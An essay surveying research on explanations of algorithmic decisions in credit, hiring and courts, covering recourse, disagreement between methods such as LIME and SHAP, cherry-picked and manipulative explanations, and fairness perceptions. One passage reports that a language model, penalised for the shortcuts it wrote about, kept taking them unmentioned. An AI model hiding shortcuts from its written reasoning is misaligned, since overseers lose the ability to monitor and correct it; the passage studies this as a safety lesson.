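In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as harmful if acting on it leaves a person worse off than doing nothing, when her effort is weighed against the benefit of a better prediction.

Vo and colleagues use car insurance as their main example. Suppose an approximate explanation leads a driver to expect that a 200-euro safety device will cut her premium by 300 euros, when the real cut is 100. If she buys the device, she loses 100 euros. They prove that an approximation can be safe for everyone only if it never overstates the gain from a change that would improve the prediction, which LIME and SHAP don't guarantee. An approximation that overstates such a gain will mislead somebody whose costs fall between the real gain and the stated one.

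One test of the idea used 100 simulated people, each described by a single feature, and a curved prediction formula. The explanation method LIME led 95 per cent of them to make themselves worse off. A second method, which matches a simpler curve to the formula at one point, misled 49 per cent. Recommendations of a specific action misled nobody, even though the program generated them at random.

An action recommendation, such as a counterfactual explanation, states one change and the exact prediction that would follow. For example, an insurer might tell a driver, "With this device, your premium will be 540 euros." The driver knows what the device would cost her, so she can ignore a bad recommendation.

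This guarantee follows almost directly from Vo and colleagues' assumptions that people know how burdensome each change would be for them, that they follow a recommendation exactly or do nothing, and that the model stays the same. It wouldn't protect an applicant who took a better-paid job without realising that the lender would reset her years of employment. They also measure benefit by the model's prediction, so a borrower who qualifies for a loan and then defaults counts as having gained. Their subjects were simulated, and real people may misunderstand even accurate advice.

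The decision-maker can also follow the no-harm rule while choosing advice that serves its own purposes. Vo and colleagues used a program to adjust the model and its recommendations together so that predictions were as accurate as possible. On German credit data, this raised a standard accuracy measure to 0.9, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for ordinary counterfactuals. But only 84 per cent of simulated applicants followed these recommendations, while all of them followed the ordinary ones. An applicant could therefore benefit from the lender's advice even though the lender could have given her better advice.

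### Finding grounds for a complaint

Recourse doesn't help someone who thinks the model was wrong about her, because it takes the model's standards as given. Huang and Grote consider three ways a decision can be wrong and ask whether a counterfactual would reveal the problem. For simplicity, they assume the model decides alone. If a person makes the final decision, the applicant also needs to know how that person used the score.

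The most familiar problem is discrimination. Several employers rejected Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, after a personality test. He had a case only if a better test result would have got him an interview. Even then, he had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that it had little bearing on the job. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that it hadn't affected his work. Another applicant with the same illness and test result might have no such reports, so learning the counterfactual that could decide Behm's case wouldn't help her.

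Perhaps Behm would also have got an interview if he had had more work experience. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem. Many counterfactuals are true of one decision, and software usually reports the one with the smallest change. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with another year's experience, and would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he should be able to demand a review on the ground of race even if the software ranks the extra year as a smaller change. This seems right, since the size of a change doesn't affect whether the employer may consider race.

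People usually can't change the features that employers and lenders shouldn't consider, so one counterfactual will rarely help someone both change the next decision and contest the last one. District P is unusual because the applicant could either move or object to the rule.

Ruling out discrimination can take many checks, because features may matter only in combination. Suppose a woman who isn't white scores 0.5 below the cut-off for an interview, and the model adds 0.3 for being white and 0.3 for being a man. Either change alone would leave her short, but both together would get her the interview. With n yes-or-no features that the employer shouldn't consider, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten.

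Huang and Grote regard this exponential growth as a serious problem, but it may not be one for modest numbers of features, since a computer can quickly score a thousand altered applications and report only those that change the result. With 30 features, though, there would be over a billion combinations. Anyone who can read the formula can avoid most of this work by looking at the weights. The checks can also miss indirect discrimination. If a model has no entry for race, nobody can switch it, but a postcode may have much the same effect.

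A decision can also be wrong because a generally sound pattern doesn't fit the person. In Huang and Grote's hypothetical example, a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun, but wouldn't if he weren't vegan. The pattern is plausible because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is 95 per cent accurate, he can argue that he is probably among the 5 per cent it gets wrong. To do this, he has to receive the counterfactual about his diet and know enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't fit him.

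The third problem is that the system may have its facts wrong. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her, perhaps from an old record or a faulty calculation. If a counterfactual stated the required ratio, she could work out that hers was already low enough. But she might instead be told that she needed a larger deposit, which wouldn't reveal the error. Huang and Grote sensibly conclude that the bank should show her the data it holds and ask her whether it is correct.

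That works for facts she can recognise, but less well for scores that come from another company. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (Leben, 2023) describes how Bank of America refused a credit card to Joseph, a Californian with an excellent ordinary credit score. The bank's letter mentioned another score from a company called SageStream, which used a neural network and data such as phone and utility payments. Joseph asked SageStream how it had calculated the score and got no satisfactory answer. He couldn't have judged whether the score was right just by seeing it on his file.

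### Evidence that a decision was unfair

Leben argues that explanations matter to the people affected because they are evidence of whether a past decision was fair. The argument relies on liberal egalitarianism, here the view that treating people differently is justified only by things they could plausibly control. On this view, two kinds of counterfactual matter:

- Positive evidence of fairness is that the person would have succeeded if she had changed something within her control. The easier the change, the stronger the evidence, so paying off 2,000 dollars of debt counts for more than paying off 5,000 and changing careers.
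- Negative evidence of fairness is that changing something irrelevant, such as her gender or race, would not have got her a better result.

Leben doesn't think an explanation has to include advice for next time or rank the factors that influenced the decision, as SHAP does. A ranking may show that income counted most against someone without showing how much more income would have changed the decision.

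The applicant from district P would have qualified if she had made every payment, which suggests the decision was fair. But she would also have qualified at a different address, which suggests it was unfair, and this evidence seems more important. Someone outside the district with the same payment and job record qualifies on 36,000 a year, while she needs 54,000. The evidence about her payments is misleading by itself, because a lender can truthfully tell everyone in a disadvantaged group what they could have done differently and still set them a higher standard.

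Whether an applicant controls a factor is also a debatable test of whether it is fair to use. Leben would exclude the education of an applicant's parents even if it predicted repayment, and many people would agree. But people only partly control their income and how long they keep a job, and few lenders could ignore both. Leben treats control as a matter of degree, which is reasonable, but someone still has to decide how much control is enough.

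Even if the lender agrees that the district penalty is unfair, the remedy depends on what caused the penalty. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh's *From Explaining to Diagnosing* distinguishes bias that a system produces by misrepresenting people from inequality in society that it records accurately. In the paper's invented hiring case, a rejected woman learns that attending an all-female college was one of the main factors in the decision. The software may have learned to count this against her from records that came mostly from men. The company can rebalance the data and retrain the system, and the woman can use the explanation to support a legal claim.

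In Fahimi and colleagues' credit case, one factor is that the applicant has no real estate loan. This looks neutral, and property may be a legitimate sign of financial reliability, but past discrimination has left women owning less of it. An applicant who doesn't know this history won't notice the connection with gender. Fahimi and colleagues think the remedy here has to be social and political, because the system accurately reflects an unequal society.

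District P could be either kind of case. The lender may have recorded late payments more strictly there, in which case correcting its records would remove the penalty. Or residents may actually default more often because the area has few secure jobs. The explanation "You would have qualified outside district P" is true in both cases, so the applicant can't tell which remedy to demand.

Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. Finding the cause in society doesn't settle what the lender should do. The lender could drop an accurate penalty and accept a few more defaults, and on Leben's view it should if residents have little control over where they live.

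### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. Behm could have checked whether the personality test kept him from getting an interview, and then whether his race did. The employer would no longer choose which counterfactual he saw. People could also use what they know about their own lives, so the decision-maker wouldn't have to guess what matters to them or collect more data about them.

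People would still have to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this with seeing a doctor about an unexplained headache. The patient knows her habits better than anyone, but she may not realise which of them is relevant until the doctor asks. Behm knew about his illness but may not have connected it with the test. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help people choose their queries, as Vredenburgh suggested. A case worker who had seen earlier disputes might also know where a model tends to go wrong.

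Case workers cost money, and queries could reveal private data or allow someone to copy the model, so Huang and Grote accept a limit on queries. But a limit does little to protect a simple model. The invented credit formula contains only five numbers (four weights and a constant). An applicant could work them all out from five well-chosen queries that returned exact scores, so the lender might as well publish the formula. With a complicated model, a limit of a few dozen queries would protect the model better but leave most combinations of inputs untested.

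In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes that anyone who receives an adverse decision should have a legal right to test the version of the model that made it. They would have 30 days to ask and could submit up to 50 altered applications. In Stewart's example, an employer's software gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The result doesn't automatically get her the interview, but it gives her grounds for an appeal in which the employer has to justify the difference.

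Under Stewart's proposal, a change that doesn't reverse the result can also be grounds for an appeal. For example, an applicant could appeal if one change moves them by more than 15 percentile points, or if the effects of at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination. This would help people who face several small disadvantages, but it would also lead to arguments about which changes should make no difference. An employer might say that "25 years' experience" is more informative than "extensive experience". Stewart leaves such disputes to whoever hears the appeal.

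Fifty queries would cover all 31 combinations of five yes-or-no features, but not the 63 combinations of six. Stewart expects standard tests to cover the main protected characteristics in 10 to 15 queries, which leaves the rest for suspicions specific to the case. That should be enough to find a feature that matters by itself, but it could easily miss one that matters only in combination with others.

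Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithms to show that explanations aren't enough. Among those with a result, people who had at least some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for people who had none. Four of the unsuccessful cases involved detailed explanations but no access to evidence.

These figures exaggerate what access would do for a typical applicant. Stewart warns that strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence and to succeed, and that lawyers may never file the cases they can't prove. One person did all the coding. Stewart also drew some cases from regulators' formal findings and settlements above 50,000 dollars, which count as successes by definition. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the complainants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with a good case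 can often do without access. The comparison therefore supports the argument only weakly.

The argument is more persuasive than the numbers. An applicant who is told she was refused because her debts are too high for her income can't check the calculation, compare herself with others or find out whether a correction would change the result. Stewart accepts that evidence isn't enough either. People also need somewhere to take a complaint, clear standards for judging it and a remedy if they win. In six of the disputes, people had full evidence about an online platform's algorithm and still lost because American law protected the platform from liability.

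The right would also depend on the test version of the system matching the version that makes decisions. A company could make the test version ignore an applicant's age while the other still penalised it. Stewart proposes unannounced audits and compulsory records to prevent this. Without them, Maria could use all 50 queries, find nothing wrong and still have lost the interview because of her age.

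## Tests of whether explanations match decisions, and who chooses them

An employer that owes Maria only an explanation can usually choose from several, so it can try to hide how much age matters without rigging the version of its software that she tests. Different explanation methods, or one method run in different ways, give different accounts of the same decision, which researchers call the disagreement problem.

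### How often explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank highly the features that the other ranked low. The methods disagreed more on German credit records, which have 20 features instead of seven. On photographs, however, LIME and SHAP agreed on about 95 per cent of the most important areas.

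They also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

More recent work has found that a single method can give different explanations of the same decision. SHAP software usually averages over a random sample of feature orders rather than all of them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran it on the same model and cases, and the features ranked most important changed substantially, sometimes including the top one. This happened for confident predictions too. LIME also relies on random samples, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that its results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

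A lender can reduce this kind of variation by taking more samples, but that won't make two different methods agree. On one set of credit data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features across all applicants. But LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

### Why they disagree

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods often compute different quantities, so disagreement is to be expected. For example, SHAP gives an exactly average income a contribution of zero, even if a linear formula weighs income heavily. LIME gives income a large weight, because changing it would change the score a lot. A letter based on SHAP would therefore leave income out, while a letter based on LIME would put it near the top.

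So the "main reason" for a refusal may mean more than one thing, even when the formula is simple enough to read. Applicants with a copy of the formula could work out both answers, but those with only a letter can't tell which one they were given.

The main reason a lender gives for a refusal can also depend on how it groups its data. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in American refusal notices. The method combines related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors and reports the factors that contributed most. Suppose three measures of credit history each add 0.1 to an applicant's risk score and her income adds 0.2. Income is the main reason if each feature is counted separately, but credit history is if its three measures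 are combined, because they add 0.3 in total. Grouping makes sense, since few people would want three versions of the same reason, but somebody has to decide which features belong together.

The lender's choice of model can also change the reasons. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared pairs of models that had reached the same decision, using SHAP to rank each model's reasons. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, the two rankings differed substantially (a rank correlation below 0.5) in 35.4 per cent of cases. Models of the same type mostly produced similar rankings. Most of the disagreement was between types, for example between linear formulas and models built from decision trees.

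Thackshanaramana explains this with an example in which the outcome depends on education multiplied by experience. A tree-based model can learn that each matters more when the other is high. A linear model can't represent this interaction, so it divides the credit among education, experience and other features that tend to accompany them. The two models may still accept and reject the same people.

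This problem differs from an unfaithful explanation because each ranking may describe its own model accurately. The defendant or applicant gets different reasons, and possibly different advice about what to change, depending on which model the organisation picked. The problem is worse in some cases than in others. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, five models trained on the same credit data shared, on average, between eight and nine of their ten most important features.

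### Choosing the explanation that suits

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, describe a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old man. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. His age weighed most heavily in the decision. If the bank mentions only his debt and income, he learns something he can act on, but not the most important reason for the refusal or that he may have grounds for a complaint.

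Explanation hacking has been compared with p-hacking, in which scientists try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. A program may generate thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, and people can search them for one they like. This can happen without dishonesty, since a bank that tunes its software to give practical advice will also tend to filter out explanations that mention age, race or sex, because nobody can act on them.

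Advice of this kind can also shift responsibility onto the people who receive it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the landlord used illegal, flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would have spread less if they had kept fountains along their walls instead of bookcases.

The results on LIME and SHAP cast doubt on the suggestion that hacking is a danger only with counterfactuals. If a second run can rank a different feature first, a lender can rerun the software until a feature it would rather not disclose drops down the list.

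Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think explanations should aim first at understanding, so the 65-year-old applicant would hear about his age even though he can't change it. That seems right in principle, but it requires a way to identify the core reasons for a decision, and different methods identify different ones. They suggest, among other things, looking for features that matter across many people, which could miss whatever was unusual about one applicant. An easier solution for this applicant is to tell him both that his age mattered and what he could change.

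The applicant from district P, whose refusal had three true explanations, is in the same position. If the lender mentions only her income, she may spend a year trying to earn more. Nothing in a letter about income would make her suspect that the lender also counts her neighbourhood against her, so she would need to be told.

### Who gains from the choice

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou report the results of ten counterfactual programs for one refused credit applicant. Some programs changed a single detail of the application, one changed all 14, and one found no answer. By switching programs, a lender could have included any of the details in the explanation.

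They describe three kinds of motive for exploiting this. The most obvious is to avoid liability. A bank can hide discrimination, and a carmaker can blame the driver for an accident that its own design helped cause.

Someone might also choose explanations to promote a belief. Suppose a model uses immigrants' language skills, jobs and government support to predict how well they will integrate. A campaigner who wants stricter immigration rules could publish explanations that mention only language and jobs. Even if all of these were true, they would give the public a distorted picture.

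The remaining motive is profit, which might lead a hospital to highlight the factors that point towards an expensive treatment.

Perhaps the most worrying case is unfair advice from a lender whose model is fair. The lender could give rejected applicants it likes short, practical advice and tell the others to double their income. Approval rates would look fair at first, and a gap would appear only when people reapplied. An auditor who checked the model but not the advice would miss the problem.

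Goethals and colleagues accept that having several explanations isn't always bad. A data scientist debugging a model for her own company can learn from all of them, and so could an applicant who received more than one. Problems arise when whoever chooses the explanation and whoever receives it want different things. Goethals and colleagues propose that governments agree on which method to use in which situation, after consulting the people affected, and that independent auditors check the explanations.

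### Whether an auditor could tell

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested how well such an audit would work. They count an explanation as cherry-picked if another one available to the provider does better by the provider's own criterion. To detect this, an auditor would need to know all the available explanations and the real criterion, but usually has to take the provider's word for both.

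The criterion is easy to disguise. In one of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns 25,000 euros and has a temporary contract. The lender's software finds five counterfactuals, two of which are:

- She would have got the loan if she earned 28,000 and were a man.
- She would have got it if she earned 26,000, had a permanent contract and were 31.

The lender's real criterion is to change as few details as possible, which favours the counterfactual that mentions her sex. But on an ordinary measure of distance, the counterfactual about the contract is slightly closer to her application (1.025 against 1.044). So the lender can look at the list, send her that one, and tell the auditor that it always picks the closest.

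Hinns and colleagues then tried this on census data, with a provider that secretly avoided any explanation involving sex, marital status or family relationships. When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, an auditor with the provider's full code could see that it often hadn't. When it claimed to change the fewest details, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, but 8 of the first 100 contradicted the claim.

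An auditor with less access would do worse. Hinns and colleagues paired runs that avoided the sensitive features with runs that didn't, and averaged the results of each over 500 people. In 25 of 100 pairs, the runs that avoided the sensitive features changed fewer details and so looked better. Random variation in the software was often larger than the effect of the cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues consider detection infeasible in almost all realistic situations if the auditor has only the explanations.

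This is partly due to the program they used, which swaps details at random and stops at the first change that works. A program that always gives the same answer, with a criterion fixed before anyone applies, would give a lender much less room to choose among explanations. Hinns and colleagues recommend this kind of standardisation over trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards.

However, a fixed criterion doesn't help if it is the wrong one. A lender could announce that it reports only changes an applicant can make, a rule many people would call considerate. It would then never mention sex, age or district P, and by Hinns and colleagues' definition it wouldn't be cherry-picking, because it would be following its stated rule.

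Auditing the explanations is also an indirect way to find discrimination. Someone with access to the model can change an applicant's sex and see whether the decision changes, without relying on the lender's letters. Nearly all applicants have only the letters, and the results of Hinns and colleagues are most discouraging for them.

### Explanations built to mislead

In all these cases the lender tells the truth selectively. Researchers have also shown that an organisation can design an explanation, or the model behind it, to give a false impression. Most of this work dates from before 2025.

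Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term "fairwashing" in 2019 for creating the false impression that a model is fair. According to Hinns and colleagues, this research mostly concerns simple, readable models that imitate a black box. Many such imitations may be about equally accurate, and some look much fairer than the original. A company can publish a fairer-looking imitation as its explanation. An auditor can check whether the imitation is less accurate for some groups than for others, but any imperfect imitation will show some differences.

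Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can discriminate against real people while LIME and SHAP make it look harmless. Both methods test a model on altered applications, which are often unlike anything a real person would submit. Slack and colleagues later built models whose counterfactual explanations seemed to offer every group equally easy ways to get a better decision, although a slight change to an application revealed a much easier way for some groups.

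These are demonstrations of what is possible, and they require someone willing to tamper with a model. They matter mainly to regulators, because an innocent-looking SHAP breakdown is weak evidence that a model is fair if the lender controls both the model and the explanation.

Other experiments tested whether misleading explanations work on people. Lakkaraju and Bastani found in 2020 that explanations written to leave out sensitive features could mislead people into trusting a model. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin recorded how 272 people responded to a model's recommendations and explanations, trained a second model to predict those responses, and used it to produce explanations designed to push people towards particular decisions.

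Each participant did one of four tasks: guessing whether someone earned more than $50,000, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, spotting biased text, or spotting toxic text. In each task, between 65 and 92 people saw explanations designed to make their decisions less fair. In the reoffending task, for example, the explanations were meant to make people expect Black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. The comparison groups saw ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations, and everyone doing the same task got the same predictions for the same cases.

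The manipulated explanations made decisions significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks, and the effect in the toxic-text task was borderline. People rated these explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice the manipulation. That is probably true, but nobody asked the participants to look for it, and most had no ordinary explanation of the same case to compare.

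Li and Yin also used the technique to help people follow good recommendations and reject bad ones, and people's decisions became more accurate in three of the four tasks. The helpful explanations were no more faithful than the harmful ones, since Li and Yin produced both without access to the original model. So an inaccurate explanation of how a model works can still improve decisions, and anyone who judges explanations only by their results would miss the inaccuracy. The same lender could use the technique for either purpose, and its staff wouldn't be able to tell which.

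The people misled here were those who read the decisions. A loan officer has more experience than an online participant and more to lose from a mistake, so the effect on her might be smaller. But she also sees far more explanations and may stop reading them carefully.

### Persuasion with true statements

In a more recent experiment, the explanations contained almost no information. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, showed 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time. People chose a route, saw a software agent's recommendation, and chose again. The recommended route was typically longer, as it might be if a shopkeeper had paid to send traffic past the shop.

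The agents differed in how they explained themselves:

| Style of explanation | How often people switched |
|---|---|
| A long, truthful text about how routes are planned in general | Over 43 per cent |
| A comparison with slower routes only | Over 43 per cent |
| General formulas for travel time | 15 per cent |
| Flattery about the person's good taste | 18 per cent |
| A plain table ranking the routes by speed, with no explanation | 10.7 per cent |

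Masters and colleagues found that people followed bad recommendations about a tenth of the time when there was no explanation, and more than four tenths of the time when there was a long text or a selective comparison. They emphasise that 88 per cent of people changed their minds at least once, but that figure is less informative because someone who sees many recommendations has many chances to switch.

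Of the two most persuasive styles, the long text was entirely truthful, and the comparison only left out the better routes. A lender could likewise tell an applicant how much worse her record is than those of its best customers, without mentioning the people with similar records whom it approved.

The study was small, and participants lost nothing by switching routes on an invented map. They could also reasonably assume that the software had traffic information the map didn't show. People would presumably be harder to persuade about their own mortgages. Even so, 88 per cent of participants chose to have one of the agents installed in their car, and the long-winded one was the most popular.

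### Models that write out their reasoning

A language model can produce an explanation without a separate method, by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Brazil's INACIA, which writes reasons for its assessments of court cases, suggests how an organisation might use this. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, so readers may treat it as one.

Google reported a counterexample in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, it was penalising a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but that didn't mean it was taking fewer of them, because the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model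 writes in its reasoning.

Someone who read only the text would have thought the training had worked. A well-meaning lender could make the same mistake. Suppose it used a language model to assess applications, found that the reasoning sometimes mentioned applicants' neighbourhoods, and trained the model not to mention them. The reasoning would mention neighbourhoods less often, but they might affect the decisions as much as before. To find out, the lender would have to change the neighbourhood in some applications and see whether the decisions changed.

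Google's result comes from one training run and concerns shortcuts, so it doesn't show how often a model's reasoning omits factors that affected a loan decision. Even before the penalty, the model's reasoning omitted some of the shortcuts it took.

A company that can read all of a model's reasoning may find clues that a summary leaves out. If the company shows a refused applicant only the summary, she has to trust that it is faithful to the full reasoning, and that this reasoning reflects how the model made its decision.

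### Explanations paid for by advertisers

Organisations have little reason to explain their decisions to people, since explanations cost money and may invite complaints. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (2023) proposes to change this by selling advertising space next to the explanations. A rejected job applicant might read, "If your CV had also included Python, you would have been invited to an interview", beside an advertisement for a Python course. Advertisers would bid for the space in a fraction of a second, as they already do on other websites, and the employer would get a share of the money.

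The applicant might well find the advertisement useful, because she has just learned what she is missing and someone is offering to teach her. If advertising paid for explanations that organisations would otherwise not provide, many people could be better off.

But the employer would then earn more from some explanations than from others. The paper gives the example of Sally, whom an employer would have interviewed if she had known Python or held a degree from a top business school. Learning Python would cost her much less than the degree. If business schools pay more for advertisements, the employer has a reason to tell her about the degree.

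The paper also simulates a lender's income from such advertisements, using German credit data scaled to 75.5 million American credit card applications a year. It assumes advertisers pay ten times as much for four of the features as for the rest.

| Lender's strategy | Advertising income per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanations | $4.5 million | |
| Favouring explanations with valuable features | $9.4 million | 110% |
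| Adding an unnecessary valuable feature | $11.2 million | 151% |
| Refusing more applicants | $14.7 million | 229% |
| Refusing more and adding unnecessary features | $45.1 million | 907% |

The percentages are alarming, but even the most profitable strategy earns only about 60 cents per application. No sensible lender would turn away a good borrower for that, especially since it would also lose the profit on the loan, which the simulation leaves out. The size of the increase also depends largely on the assumed prices. Choosing a different explanation, however, costs the lender almost nothing, so lenders are probably much more likely to give people worse advice than to refuse more of them.

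The paper also acknowledges an objection of principle. If organisations owe people explanations out of respect, it seems wrong to give explanations because they attract advertisers. This objection is less persuasive when the alternative is no explanation. A newspaper can carry advertisements and still report honestly if the advertisers don't choose the stories. The equivalent safeguard would be for the lender to choose an explanation without knowing how much any of the options would earn, but under the proposed system it would know, or could soon learn.

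### What lenders and employers actually do

None of these experiments observed a real lender or employer choosing an explanation to send. They used public datasets, simulated providers and online participants, so their figures are not rates of misconduct. A disagreement rate of 35.4 per cent means that an organisation often has a choice of explanations, but not that it misuses that choice.

This may be more or less common in practice than the experiments suggest. Most of the deployments that Bhatt and colleagues studied in 2019 served engineers, who have no motive to deceive themselves, and the advertising paper still described explanations for consumers as rare in 2023. But American lenders have long had to send people the main reasons for a refusal, and Wells Fargo's work suggests that banks are interested in automating the choice of reasons. An applicant can also receive an arbitrary explanation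 from someone who means no harm, as the data scientists who used their favourite method show.

The absence of known cases isn't very reassuring, because an applicant who receives a true but selective explanation has nothing to report. Regulators could learn more by requiring lenders to keep the explanations they generated but didn't send. Those records would expose a lender that repeatedly discarded explanations about race or age, but not one that had chosen software that never produced them.

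## Experiments on how explanations affect the people judged and the people judging

A selective explanation may make the person who receives it feel better. Much of the experimental research on explanations measures these feelings. Researchers describe a decision to people and ask how fair it seems, how much they trust it, or whether they would appeal. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) distinguish perceived fairness from formal fairness, which a system has if its outputs meet a mathematical standard such as equal approval rates for different groups. They point out that a system can meet the standard and still seem unjust to people. It is more worrying when an unfair decision seems fair, because people who believe it was fair have no reason to challenge it.

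### Trusting a ruling and giving up an appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked in general, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Both groups still leaned towards appealing on average, since the middle of the scale is 4.

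Fewer appeals are good if the ruling was right, because the loser saves money and worry and the court has time for other cases. But if the ruling was wrong, someone gives up a case she should have won, and the court doesn't find out about its mistake. Suppose 1,000 people lose in court, 100 of them wrongly, and explanations cut the share who appeal from 50 to 40 per cent in both groups. The courts then hear 90 fewer unfounded appeals and 10 fewer justified ones. This trade-off might be acceptable for parking fines but not for prison sentences.

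A useful explanation would persuade people with hopeless cases to give up and show others what to challenge. To test for this, researchers would have to give some participants a sound ruling and others a ruling with a mistake. The three groups that ResponseSource describes read different explanations, but the ruling's correctness didn't vary between them, so comparing the groups can't separate well-founded acceptance from misplaced trust.

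A general explanation of how the AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the particular recommendation. This suggests that people weren't mainly learning that their own ruling was correct, since someone who knows how the software works has some reason to trust it but still doesn't know whether it made a mistake in her case.

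The researchers attribute 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust to people feeling respected. One of them, Marius Claudy, says explanations help people feel that "their perspectives and concerns are being taken seriously". A court that explains itself shows respect, and on the dignitarian view that is valuable whatever the result. But a description of the software is not evidence that anyone considered the litigant's arguments.

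### Real reasons and empty ones

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) separated the effect of information from the effect of merely receiving a reason. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three invented official decisions, on an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's request for a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre, and a graduate's application for a master's course in psychology. About half of the participants read letters signed by an official, and the others read letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings.

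Each participant saw one of five kinds of letter. The mother's letter, for example, contained one of the following:

- only the refusal;
- the refusal and a sentence saying that places are allocated under the applicable regulations;
- the refusal and the general criteria, such as the capacity of the centres she had chosen;
- the criteria and the cause, which was that none of those centres had a free place;
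- the criteria and a counterfactual, which was that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the fairness rating across the three decisions, compared with a bare refusal.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
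| Criteria and cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| Criteria and counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |

People rated automated decisions almost 0.6 points below human ones when a refusal came without reasons, but only about 0.2 points below when it came with reasons about the individual case.

The decision was the same in every version of the letter. Part of the increase is still reasonable, because giving someone real reasons is part of treating her fairly. That can't explain the effect of mentioning the regulations. A public authority always has to follow them, so the sentence gave the mother no information. Yet mentioning them had about a quarter of the effect of stating the true cause when the decision was automated, and almost half when an official had made it. In the university case, people rated an official's decision no fairer with individual reasons than with the empty sentence.

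Lindermayr and colleagues suggest a mechanism from research on persuasion. People tend to think carefully about information when they are motivated and have attention to spare, and to rely on superficial cues when they aren't or don't. An official-sounding sentence may be such a cue. The framework is at an early stage, and they haven't tested it.

Real reasons raised the ratings much more than empty ones in most of the comparisons, which gives organisations some incentive to provide real ones. But the participants couldn't check whether the reasons were true, so a plausible false reason would presumably have raised the ratings just as much.

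### Human judges and robot judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments in the United States, with 1,710 and 5,086 participants. Each participant read a story in which a decision went against John Smith. In the first experiment, he was denied a refund for a camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second experiment used only the bail story.

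The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could follow the reasoning. In the "interpretable" version, the decision-maker used a flowchart, and anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered. In the other version, the reasoning was too complex to describe in simple terms. Participants saw neither the flowchart nor a reason for John's result.

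| Change to the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
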